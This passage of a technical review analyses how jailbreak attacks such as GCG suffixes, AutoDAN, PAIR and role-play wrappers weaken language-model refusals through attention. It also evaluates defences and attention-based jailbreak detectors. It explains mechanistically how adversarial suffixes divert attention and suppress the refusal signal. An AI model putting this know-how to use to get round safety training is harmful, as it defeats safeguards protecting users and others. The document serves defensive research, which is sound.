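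The poor transfer counts against any simple, universal sign of success at the last token. It's weaker evidence that the attacks work by different mechanisms, because a probe can score well by recognising the method. Suppose one method succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 10%. A probe that learned only to tell the two methods apart could predict the outcome correctly for 90% of their prompts without learning why any particular prompt succeeded. It would have no basis for predicting outcomes for a third method. Training and testing probes within a single method would remove this shortcut.

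The probes also don't measure attention. Two wrappers could draw the same amount of attention away from the request but replace the lost information with different content, so the activations at the last token would differ. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a universal detector than against distraction as an explanation.

### Whether attention breaks the link between harm and refusal

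Harm registered at the end of the instruction doesn't yet amount to a refusal, because attention still has to carry the information to the template tokens. A positive harm signal together with a negative refusal signal therefore leaves three possibilities:

- Attention brings too little of the information about harm to the template tokens.
- The information arrives, but the wrapper supplies other content that cancels its effect.
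- The information arrives without interference, but the later computation at the template tokens fails to turn it into a refusal.

The failure comes after attention only in the last of these. The others correspond to distraction and hijacking, so Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness and refusal is compatible with both accounts.

One of Zhao and colleagues' own experiments shows that the link can depend on attention. They added the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless instructions, changing the instruction tokens but not the template tokens, so the change could affect the answer only through attention from later tokens. This raised the refusal rate to as much as 94% in Llama-3 8B, but the effect was much smaller in Llama-2 and Qwen2. They suggest that a harm signal isn't always enough for a refusal, in which case the failure could occur later in the computation.

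The suffix results also narrow down where attention could fail. Zhao and colleagues measure the harm signal at the end of the whole instruction, which in a suffix attack is presumably the last token of the suffix. That token can get information about the request only through attention. If its harm signal really reflects the request, attention has carried that information past the suffix, and the failure must occur over the few template tokens that follow. A general loss of attention to the request would not explain this pattern, but a loss in the particular heads that carry information to the template tokens could.

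The best evidence that refusal can fail after attention comes from models that Zhao and colleagues retrained to comply. The researchers report that the refusal signal in these models changed little, as did the harm signal. If the refusal signal was still present at the last template token, the information had reached that token and the model complied anyway. Jailbreak prompts generally suppress the refusal signal at that token, so the failure has mostly happened by then, while attention is still bringing in information from the request and the wrapper.

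Zhao and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they leave the role of attention between the two positions to future work. A direct test of that role would be to identify the heads that carry the harm signal from the instruction to the template tokens, then check whether those heads stop carrying it in successful attacks but still carry it in failed ones.

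## Whether lost attention causes the failure to refuse

A harmful request usually receives less attention inside a jailbreak prompt than alone. If the model complies because of this loss, which is the distraction account, restoring the attention should restore the refusal. If it complies because of what the surrounding text adds, restoring the attention may not be enough. Before testing either prediction, researchers have to find out how much of the loss comes from the jailbreak and how much from the prompt being longer.

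### Attention lost to length alone

Suppose an attention head is updating the last token of a prompt with 10 request tokens that each score 2 and 10 template tokens that each score 1. The request's share of the attention is

10e² / (10e² + 10e) = 73.9 / 101.1 = 0.73

Adding 60 neutral tokens that each score 1 raises the denominator to 264.2, and the request's share falls to 0.28. The attention rate is then 0.28 / 0.73 = 0.38, even though the added text isn't adversarial.

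An attention sink makes the drop much smaller. If the same prompt also has a start marker that scores 6.3, the request's share is 0.114 without the neutral tokens and 0.091 with them, an attention rate of 0.80. The same 60 tokens can therefore remove most of one head's attention to the request but only a fifth of another's, so no single correction for length works for every head.

Prompt length could also explain part of Pu and colleagues' ranking of five attack methods, because their score is an average attention weight per sensitive word. If a head spread its attention evenly over a prompt of n tokens, each token would get a weight of 1/n. A prompt of 104 tokens would then score 0.0096, which is PAIR's score on Llama-2 7B, and one of 189 tokens would score 0.0053, which is BaitAttack's. These lengths are calculated from the scores, not taken from the paper, and real heads don't spread their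 attention evenly. Still, less than a doubling in length could produce the full range of scores.

Pu and colleagues don't report the prompts' lengths or a comparison at equal length. Their formula divides by the number of tokens, but this doesn't correct for length, because the average attention weight per token falls as a prompt grows. Multiplying each score by the prompt's length would be a simple first check, since perfectly even attention would then score 1 at any length.

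Dilution by harmless text can still affect a model's judgement. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrails, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe, on harmful texts surrounded by Wikipedia passages. The average share flagged as unsafe fell from 76% in the shortest documents (256 words) to 25% in the longest (32,768 words). When copies of the harmful text filled the same space instead, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Length has some effect of its own, but most of the decline comes from dilution.

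In the six guardrails whose attention the researchers examined, the attention weight on the harmful text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest documents. After they controlled for length, attention and detection still had a correlation of 0.56. However, this figure pools 48 combinations of six guardrails and eight lengths, so much of the variation that remains after controlling for length may be between guardrails. A guardrail that attends more to harmful text may also detect it better for other reasons.

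Extra text affects refusal less consistently in chat models. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested models acting as agents and found that padding shifted their refusal rates unpredictably. Some models refused significantly more often, whereas simple dilution predicts fewer refusals. The paper suggests that something other than safety training may trigger the additional refusals, so they are only weak evidence against the distraction account. But they make it unsafe to assume that chat models respond to dilution as guardrails do.

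### What a suffix of fixed length rules out

Hu and colleagues kept the suffix at 60 tokens throughout the GCG search, so suffix length can't explain why Gemma2 9B's median attention rate fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. In the example with the start marker, the same fall would require each suffix token to score about 3.2, well above the request's score of 2.

The attention rate can also fall because the request's own attention scores fall. A head's query comes from the activation at the template token, and after the first layer this activation contains information from the suffix. A later head may attend less to the request because earlier layers have already pushed the model towards compliance. Lost attention would then be a consequence of the attack's success rather than its cause, and a median over all layers can't distinguish between the two.

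The comparison also needs harmless requests in the same wrappers, because Hu and colleagues measured attention rates only on harmful requests. If a suffix draws as much attention away from a request for a bread recipe, the loss of attention is a general effect of the suffix. That loss could still weaken refusal when the request is harmful, but a low attention rate alone wouldn't show that it did.

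Ben-Tov and colleagues ran a version of this control for their dominance score by attaching their six kinds of suffix, all about 20 tokens long, to ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a public test of helpfulness. The optimised suffixes again dominated the template tokens unusually strongly, so hijacking in this sense evidently doesn't require a harmful request.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) makes fuller use of harmless requests. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic, grammatical form and output format, then puts both into the same four role-play wrappers. Subtracting the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones cancels out any effect the wrapper has equally on both, including any effect of its length.

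They compared the contrast inside a wrapper, d, with the contrast for the plain requests, r:

remaining contrast = (d · r) / (r · r)

A value of 1 means the wrapper leaves the contrast at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains in the original direction. In successful attacks, the contrast stayed strong at the request's own tokens but weakened at the template tokens that open the model's turn. Where the researchers could compare the two outcomes, it was weaker in attacks that succeeded than in those the model refused.

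This is good evidence that information about harm gets lost or cancelled between the request and the answer, and it extends the finding to readable wrappers. It doesn't show that reduced attention to the request is the cause, because the contrast measures activations rather than attention. Chowdhury and colleagues also restored refusal by reversing selected changes that role-play had made at the template tokens. Those changes therefore affect whether the model refuses, but reversing them doesn't show how the wrapper caused them.

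### Sharpening attention

Attention Sharpening, Hu and colleagues' own defence, divides the attention scores by a *temperature* T below 1 before the softmax:

a_i = A · exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

The sum covers the tokens of the prompt, and A is the total attention weight the head originally gave them. The adjustment changes how the head distributes this weight among the tokens, but not the total. Dividing by a small T magnifies the differences between scores, so the highest-scoring tokens gain weight and the others lose it.

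Whether the request gains attention depends on which tokens it competes with. The table shows two earlier examples at a temperature of 0.5: the request diluted by 60 neutral tokens (with no start marker) and the four-token prompt with a wrapper that scores 2.40.

| | Request's weight at T = 1 | Request's weight at T = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 neutral tokens added | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| One wrapper token that outscores the request | 0.10 | 0.02 |

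Sharpening reverses much of the dilution in the first case, but it makes the distraction worse in the second, raising the wrapper's weight from 0.55 to 0.75. An optimised suffix may well resemble the second case. Sharpening would also move weight from the request to a high-scoring attention sink. Chen and colleagues use a similar method to help guardrails, but they sharpen only heads that attend selectively to harmful text, partly to avoid this problem.

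Hu and colleagues tested their defence on jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded, made with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot examples. They compared it with Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM, which alter the prompt or its internal vectors. The win rate is the percentage of 805 ordinary requests for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older model's. All figures are averages over four models.

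| Defence | Attack success rate | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 83.15 |
| Attention Sharpening | 0.51 | 80.72 |
| Token Highlighter | 0.48 | 82.91 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.29 | 66.06 |

Attention Sharpening halves the attack success rate and lowers answer quality modestly, but Token Highlighter does slightly better on both measures without adjusting attention weights. SmoothLLM blocks the most attacks but badly damages ordinary answers. The researchers meant to tune the other two defences to match the attack success rate under Attention Sharpening, but even the lightest SmoothLLM setting they tried blocked far more attacks. SmoothLLM's lower win rate may therefore be partly due to its being set stronger than the comparison required.

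The starting rate of 1.00 is also partly due to selection, because Hu and colleagues kept prompts that had succeeded once. They appear to have sampled answers with some randomness, so a second run without any defence might have scored below 1.00. A separate test avoids this problem by running GCG afresh against models that already had the defence. GCG's average success rate was 0.42 without sharpening, 0.34 at T = 0.4 and 0.23 at T = 0.2. Most of the benefit was in the more vulnerable models. The rate fell from 0.63 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 0.11 to 0.09 for Llama-3.1 8B.

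Sharpening seems to make attacks fail, but this doesn't confirm that it works by restoring attention to the request. Hu and colleagues expect the defence to work in either of two ways. If attention concentrates on the request, the model should recognise the harm and refuse. If it concentrates on the wrapper, the model may miss the request's intent and fail to produce a harmful answer on its topic. Because they predict fewer successful attacks in both cases, we can't tell from the lower success rate which one happened.

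The second possibility is also a problem for the distraction account, in which attacks get stronger as the request loses attention. Both could be true only if there were a middle range in which the request gets too little attention to trigger a refusal but enough for the model to answer it. That is possible, especially if different heads handle the two jobs. Hu and colleagues could test it by measuring attention rates with the defence switched on and by counting refusals separately from irrelevant answers, since their attack success rate treats both as failed attacks.

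### Weakening the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence, *Hijacking Suppression*, is designed to weaken the wrapper's influence. It takes the contributions that tokens in the user's message make to the closing template tokens, across all heads and layers, and multiplies the 1% with the largest attention weights by 0.1. The method doesn't require identifying the wrapper's tokens, so it can run on any prompt.

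The researchers tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts for each of three models. They chose 60% that had succeeded, 20% that had failed and 20% that were borderline, so the starting success rate was 60% by design.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in win rate | Change in knowledge test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2 2B | 60% | 9% | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.9 | −0.6 |
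| Llama-3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | −1.6 | −0.6 |

This evidence is stronger than the results for Attention Sharpening. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random variation between runs can't explain the drop. The intervention also targets the template tokens, where knockout had already shown that these attacks take effect. Quality fell only slightly, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

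The method also separates the two accounts better. Scaling down a contribution has the same effect as lowering its attention weight after the softmax, without giving the freed weight to other tokens. The request therefore gains no attention in the layer where the change is made, yet most of the attacks fail. This favours the view that the suffix's own contribution matters.

However, changing a template token's activation in one layer also changes its queries in later layers, so attention might return to the request there without further intervention. Ben-Tov and colleagues don't report attention on the request with the defence running, so they can't rule this out. They also compare the defence only with the unmodified model. Removing an equal amount of attention from other parts of the prompt would show whether the choice of contributions matters, as the matched knockout did for the prefill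 attack. Because every prompt used GCG, the results may not apply to handwritten wrappers, which dominate the template tokens much less.

### Correlation, necessity and sufficiency

The claim that lost attention causes compliance could mean that lost attention is *sufficient* for compliance or that it is *necessary*. It would be sufficient if removing attention from a plain harmful request made the model comply. It would be necessary if restoring attention to the request stopped a jailbreak prompt from working. The experiments so far support related claims, but most don't test either of these directly.

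| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention on the request falls as GCG improves a suffix | A correlation between attention and the strength of an attack | Whether the fall is a cause or an effect |
| Blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens defeats nearly all attacks | The path is necessary | Whether the attack needs the suffix's content or the request's loss of attention |
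| Copying attention outputs from a successful attack makes most failed ones succeed | What attention delivers to the template tokens is usually sufficient | Which part of the copied output matters |
| Flattening a few heads makes a model answer plain harmful requests | Misdirected attention in those heads is sufficient | Whether wrappers change the same heads in this way |
| Scaling down the strongest contributions defeats most GCG attacks | Those contributions are usually necessary | Whether attention returns to the request in later layers |

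Zhou and colleagues' results for flattened heads come closest to showing that lost attention is enough to cause the failure to refuse, because the prompts contained no jailbreak text. But flattening may change attention more drastically than a jailbreak wrapper does, and it gives the head new content from the rest of the prompt as well as less from the request. In reasoning models, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) ablated the 60 heads whose relative attention to the harmful request declined most as the reasoning grew longer. This weakened the refusal signal more than ablating random heads did.

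Padding experiments suggest that a general loss of attention to the request doesn't reliably stop a model from refusing, since some models refuse more when the prompt gets longer. If the distraction account is right, it probably applies to particular attention heads. None of the findings in the table shows that the loss is necessary for the failure to refuse, because none of the experiments restores attention to the request while leaving the wrapper's influence intact.

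### Restoring attention to the request alone

Chen and colleagues ran the closest published experiment to this one, but they tested guardrails on harmful text surrounded by neutral filler, not chat models on jailbreak wrappers. They chose the 5% of heads that attended most selectively to the harmful text across all document lengths. They multiplied these heads' attention weights on the harmful text by 2, 4 or 8 at the token where the guardrail makes its decision, then rescaled each head's weights to sum to 1. The share of harmful texts flagged rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points, respectively. The same multiplication in randomly chosen heads changed the share by no more than 0.3 points.

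This is direct evidence that lost attention can cause some failures to recognise harm. But the largest boost to attention produced less than a third of the gain from hiding all the filler, which raised the share of these texts that the guardrails flagged from 47.8% to 70.2%. This result may understate the role of attention, because the boost affected only one token and left the flow of information between earlier tokens unchanged.

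The control with random heads is also weaker than it looks. Random heads probably attend less to the harmful text, so the same multiplier moves much less attention in them. Multiplying a weight w by 8 and rescaling gives 8w / (1 + 7w), so a head that starts with 0.10 of its attention on the harmful text ends with 0.47, while one that starts with 0.002 ends with 0.016. A fairer control would move the same amount of attention in both groups.

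For jailbreaks, a decisive version would start with a successful optimised suffix. In every layer, the researcher would restore the request's attention weight at the template tokens to its value in the plain prompt and leave all other weights unchanged. The researcher would let the weights sum to more than 1, because rescaling them would also weaken the suffix and make the two explanations hard to separate again. A suffix suits this test because it can't change the content that heads take from the request.

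The earlier dominance score example shows what the experiment could measure. The request supplies 2 units of refusal signal per unit of attention weight, and the suffix subtracts 1 unit in total. Without the suffix, the request gets two-thirds of the attention and the start marker gets the rest.

| Condition | Request's weight | Signal from the request | Signal from the suffix | Total refusal signal |
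| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Request with suffix | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Only the request's attention restored | 0.67 | 1.33 | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| Only the suffix's contribution removed | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The suffix lowers the refusal signal by 1.33 units. Lost attention accounts for 0.33 of this and the suffix's own contribution for 1.00, so distraction explains a quarter of the loss and hijacking the rest. With other numbers, the proportions could be reversed. In a real model the two parts wouldn't add up exactly, because each layer affects the next, but running both interventions on the same prompts would still show which restores more refusals.

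The experiment would also need harmless requests with the same suffixes as a control, since an intervention can restore refusal by making the model refuse everything. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, adding a harm direction at every position under the prefill attack restored refusal for 58% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40% of harmless ones. When the direction was added only where the answer begins, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. A second control would move the same amount of attention to the request in heads unrelated to refusal.

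If restoring attention to the request made the model refuse harmful requests again without making it refuse harmless ones, lost attention would be necessary for those attacks to work. If the model still complied, the next step would be to remove the suffix's contribution as well. If refusals returned only after that second change, the result would support the hijacking explanation. If the model complied even then, the result would suggest that the failure occurs after attention.

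## Detecting jailbreak prompts from attention

A detector only needs an attention pattern that reliably differs between attacks and ordinary prompts and appears before the model starts answering. The pattern doesn't have to be what causes the model to comply.

### From attention weights to a decision

A chat model processes the whole prompt in one pass before it produces the first token of its answer, and a detector can record all the attention weights computed in that pass. There are too many weights to use directly. Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, computes about 20 million for a 200-token prompt, and the number changes with the prompt's length. The detector therefore reduces the weights to a fixed set of *features*, such as an average over all heads or the attention on a fixed piece of text. A formula or a trained classifier combines the features into a score, and the detector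 flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

The *true positive rate* is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Some papers report *precision*, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, or the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

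Suppose a detector gives three attacks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign prompts scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The results depend on the threshold.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.65 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0/4 = 0 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.80 |

*AUROC* measures how well the scores separate the two groups without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and the attack scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Most papers on attention-based detectors instead emphasise results at a single threshold.

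### What counts as an attack

Papers on jailbreak detection use the same name for three different tasks:

- Detecting a *harmful request* means flagging any prompt that asks for something the model should refuse, with or without a wrapper.
- Detecting a *jailbreak attempt* means flagging prompts that try to get past the model's safety training, whether or not they work.
- Detecting a *successful jailbreak* means flagging only the attempts that a particular model would answer harmfully.

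A detector's error rates can depend on what it is meant to detect, even when its decisions stay the same. For example, a test set might contain 200 harmless prompts, 100 plain harmful requests that the model refuses, and 100 jailbreak prompts, of which 40 succeed. A detector that flags all 100 jailbreak prompts and nothing else makes no errors if it is meant to detect jailbreak prompts, but it has 60 false positives if it is meant to detect only successful ones.

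| Target | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | 100/200 = 50% | 0/200 = 0% |
| Jailbreak attempt | 100/100 = 100% | 0/300 = 0% |
| Successful jailbreak | 40/40 = 100% | 60/360 = 17% |

The same prompt can jailbreak Vicuna but fail on Llama-2, so a detector of successful jailbreaks needs separate labels for each model it protects.

### Attention entropy and a written warning

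Pu and colleagues built a detector on attention entropy, their measure of how widely a model spreads its attention. It calculates a risk score for each prompt:

risk = attention entropy + β · H, where H = −Σ_i Σ_j a_ij log a_ij

Here a_ij is the weight that prompt token i gives to token j, and β sets the importance of the second term. They call H *conditional entropy*, which normally measures how hard each token is to predict from the ones before it. But they calculate it from attention weights rather than the model's predictions, so both terms measure how spread out the attention is. This may be why changing β from 0 to 10 made almost no difference to their results.

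H also rises steeply with prompt length because it sums the entropy of every token, so a long harmless document could easily score higher than a short attack. If each token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, H would be 42 for a 20-token prompt and 863 for a 200-token prompt.

When a prompt scores above the threshold, the system adds a warning that the text may contain harmful instructions, asks the model to look for them first, and then lets it answer. Pu and colleagues tested this defence against nine attack methods on a subset of AdvBench, with GPT-4o judging the answers. They compared it with Self-Reminder, which adds a plain safety reminder to the prompt, and with two other defences. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

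| Defence | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.6 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| Filter for improbable text | 42.8 | 43.4 | 40.1 |
| Self-Reminder | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| SafeDecoding | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Risk score and warning | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

On Llama-2 7B, the reminder alone cut the success rate from 44.6% to 3.4%, so the warning text may account for nearly all of the drop to 1.7%. The tables don't include a false positive rate or the share of attacks flagged. A score that flagged every prompt might have done just as well. Adding the same warning to all prompts would show whether the attention score contributes anything.

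### A small model's attention to its system prompt

Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, use a separate small model as the detector. They give it a short system prompt, such as one telling it to refuse any command to ignore instructions, followed by the user's message. The small model generates one token, and they record the last-layer attention weights from that token to each token of the system prompt. These weights are the features, and because the system prompt is fixed, every message produces the same number of them. For example, a 20-token system prompt and 32 heads give 640 features.

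They standardised the weights within each head and passed them to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on 1,400 jailbreak prompts from 14 categories and 4,500 benign chatbot prompts that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia text. They tested it on 269 known jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, 577 new variants written by a system of cooperating language models, and 2,000 ordinary factual questions. The labels marked jailbreak attempts, whether or not any model complied.

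To keep false alarms very rare, the researchers compared detectors at thresholds where precision was above 0.99. The table shows the F1 scores, including those of random forests trained on text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning).

| Detector | Known jailbreaks | New jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention in Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Attention in Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI ada-2 embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
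| Sentence Transformer embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With Phi-2, the detector's F1 score of 0.86 at a precision of 0.99 corresponds to a true positive rate of about 76%. It would catch roughly 440 of the 577 new jailbreaks and wrongly flag about four of the 2,000 factual questions, a false positive rate of 0.2%. With Phi-3.5-mini, it would catch only about 45% of the jailbreaks.

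The low false positive rate is less impressive than it looks, because almost any feature of the text would separate a long set of jailbreak instructions from a benign question like the one about how old the actress who played Matilda is now. Harmless role-play scenes or long harmless instructions would be a harder test.

The comparison with embeddings is more informative because both methods were tested on the same data, and attention did clearly better than ada-2 on the new jailbreaks. But Siska and Sankaran tried several system prompts and appear to have chosen the best one for each model by its results on those same jailbreaks. They had no similar choice to make for the embedding classifiers, so this selection may explain part of the gap.

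The attention signal was also weaker in Phi-3.5-mini, which had safety training, than in Phi-2, even though Phi-3.5-mini declined or deflected 41% of the new jailbreaks and Phi-2 only 8%. Siska and Sankaran suggest that fine-tuned models may be less suitable for this kind of detector. Two models are too few to establish that, but if it holds, the detector would have to run on a separate model rather than on the chat model it protects.

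### Attention with and without a safety prefix

Bao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PADD*, run each prompt through the chat model twice, once as written and once after a prefix that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. They average the attention weights over all heads and layers, discard the weights on the prefix, and compare the remaining attention patterns. The comparison uses two measures:

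K = Σ_i q_i log(q_i / r_i)

H = average over positions t of |h(t) − h′(t)|

In the first formula, q_i and r_i are the attention that the last token gives to token i without and with the prefix. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two patterns, so it grows as they become more different. In the second formula, h(t) and h′(t) are the entropies of the attention at position t without and with the prefix, each divided by its maximum. H measures how much the prefix changes the spread of attention across the whole prompt.

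The detector's score is K/H. Bao and colleagues expect attacks to have a high K because the prefix disturbs the model's attention just before the answer, and a low H because attention elsewhere stays fixed on a few harmful tokens.

After removing the weights on the prefix, Bao and colleagues apply softmax a second time so that the remaining weights sum to 1. As a result, K partly reflects how much attention the prefix attracts, as well as how it redistributes attention within the prompt. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and the prefix halves both. Their relative shares stay the same, so dividing each weight by the sum would give 0.75 and 0.25 with or without the prefix. Softmax gives 0.60 and 0.40 without the prefix but 0.55 and 0.45 with it.

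The researchers used 500 prompts per model to set the threshold, choosing the value with the largest difference between true and false positive rates. The thresholds ranged from 23 for Qwen3 to 262 for Vicuna, so each model needs its own calibration.

They then tested the detector on 1,600 jailbreak prompts for each model, split equally among GCG, AutoDAN, DeepInception and ready-made templates. The calibration set contained no DeepInception or template prompts. The harmless prompts included 250 questions from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The table compares PADD with HSF, an earlier detector that uses the model's activations at the last few tokens of the prompt. All figures are percentages.

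| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PADD | False rejections, PADD | Attack success, HSF | False rejections, HSF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | 39.5 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 7B | 18.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 44.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 10.4 |

The false rejection rates of zero are encouraging, but they appear to come only from the 250 XSTest questions. A detector that makes no errors on 250 prompts could still have a true error rate of about 1.2%.

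Bao and colleagues try to detect only successful jailbreaks. They label a prompt as adversarial only if the model gives a harmful answer, so most of the 1,600 jailbreak prompts for Llama-3 count as benign. They compute the F1 score with benign prompts as the positive class. With these labels, a detector that flagged every jailbreak prompt and no harmless one would score only 45%, while PADD scored 97.1%. That score and PADD's other results imply that it stopped 99% of the successful attacks and let through more than nine in ten of the failed ones.

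Sorokoletova and colleagues also used attention weights, but could only weakly predict whether a poem would get a safe answer. The studies used different models, attacks and features, so PADD may use a better signal. But its high accuracy in predicting attack success needs independent confirmation, especially because another result in the PADD paper is hard to reconcile with it.

The researchers recalibrated the Llama-3 threshold five times, each time on about 80% of the calibration data, and used the original test set. On average, 2.0% of attacks succeeded, up from 0.4% in the main experiment, and the detector rejected 6.7% of harmless prompts, up from 5.2%. Raising the threshold lets more attacks through but rejects fewer harmless prompts, and lowering it does the opposite, so a new threshold alone can't make both rates worse on the same prompts. Something else must have differed between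 the experiments.

The safety prefix matters more than either measure, K or H. When Bao and colleagues replaced the prefix with "####", average attack success across the four models rose from 1.8% to 21.4%. Removing K raised it to 11.6%, and removing H raised it to 3.2%. Running the prompt a second time added about 0.4 seconds on four graphics cards, while generating an answer took 3 to 29 seconds.

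### Detectors that read head outputs

A detector can also use the heads' outputs instead of their attention weights. These outputs reflect the content at each token as well as its attention weight.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) presents maps of attention weights, averaged over heads and prompts, that show small, localised differences between jailbreak and benign prompts. The maps only illustrate these differences, and the paper's classifier instead uses the outputs of attention modules or whole layers.

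For each layer, the researchers arrange these outputs in a three-dimensional table with one axis for prompts, one for token positions and one for the numbers in each vector. They approximate the table as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

X_ntk ≈ Σ_r A_nr · B_tr · C_kr

Here X_ntk is the k-th number in the vector at position t of prompt n. A_nr measures how strongly pattern r appears in prompt n, while B and C describe where the pattern occurs in the text and in the vectors. Each prompt then has just 20 numbers, which a small classifier uses to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

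Kadali and Papalexakis tested this on eight models and found high F1 scores in all of them, even in early layers. One of the eight was Mamba, which has no attention heads. Jailbreak prompts can evidently be detected even without attention, perhaps because their wording is so distinctive. The prompts were mostly role-play and explicit orders to ignore safety rules, and none used optimised suffixes. The task was to detect jailbreak attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

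They also used the classifier to choose which layers a Llama-3.1 8B model with its refusals removed would skip while processing a prompt. Skipping layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 benign prompts. Skipping only the attention modules blocked 61 jailbreaks and disrupted 8 benign prompts. A truncated or incoherent answer to a jailbreak counted as a block, so these figures are not detection rates.

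Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, work with individual heads. They take each head's output at the last template token, a vector a of 128 numbers in most of their models, and train a linear classifier to estimate the chance that the prompt is malicious:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers keep the 16 heads that are most accurate on a separate set of prompts and average their estimates. Selecting heads is important because, in a comparison of 15 kinds of activation in each layer, head outputs had the lowest accuracy averaged across all heads, but the best heads were more accurate than any other kind of activation.

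Across 13 test sets, the detector's mean accuracy was 91.9% with Llama-3.1 8B and 92.1% with Llama-2 13B, compared with 92.0% for GPT-5-mini, a commercial model given the same prompts to classify. Five of these sets overlap with the sources of the training data. On the other eight, the means were 93.1%, 94.0% and 94.0%, respectively, so the detector still roughly matches GPT-5-mini, which is much more expensive.

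Accuracy varied far more between test sets than between detectors, as these four show.

| Test set | Contents | AISA on Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EJ-OO | Nine types of automated jailbreak and ordinary instructions | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| WildGuardTest | Malicious and benign prompts written by models | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| FQ-PH | Forbidden questions and harmless ones that sound harmful | 78.9% | 75.6% |
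| AEGIS-2 | Prompts labelled by people | 72.2% | 79.9% |

AISA separated automated jailbreaks from ordinary instructions nearly perfectly, but it was wrong about one time in five when separating forbidden questions from harmless questions on sensitive topics. A detector can do well on the first test by recognising unusual wording, but the second requires it to recognise harm.

The 13 sets also test for different things, since some contain plain harmful requests and others contain jailbreak prompts. Another test suggests that AISA can detect an attack even if the attack fails. Using the attention heads of Llama-3.1 8B, AISA was 98.9% accurate on a test with attacks designed for Mistral 7B, many of which may not work on Llama.

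Yin and colleagues built a detector that requires no classifier training, though it needs labelled examples to select the components it uses. They look for components whose activations overlap little between harmful and benign prompts, standardise those activations, and combine the strongest into a score. The detector doesn't rely only on the heads that stay active under attack.

The detector is meant to flag harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak wrapper. The evaluation used ten collections with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The baseline treated the model's own refusal as a sign that a prompt was harmful. The overall scores give more weight to larger collections.

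| Model | Model's own refusals | Detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |

WildGuard, a separate model trained to classify harmful text, scored 0.880. The detector scored slightly higher with Llama-3 but lower with the other three models. The detector helped most where the model rarely refused, which supports the view that a model can contain information about harm without acting on it. On one set of adversarial prompts from HarmBench, however, Llama-2's own refusals scored higher than the detector (0.832 against 0.797).

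### Are weights or outputs the better signal?

None of these papers' main results compares the attention weights and outputs of the same heads on the same prompts. Song and colleagues show that a few head outputs are more useful than the other activations they tested, but this doesn't show how those outputs compare with attention weights. Siska and Sankaran compare attention weights with embeddings from other models, which don't describe Phi-2's internal processing.

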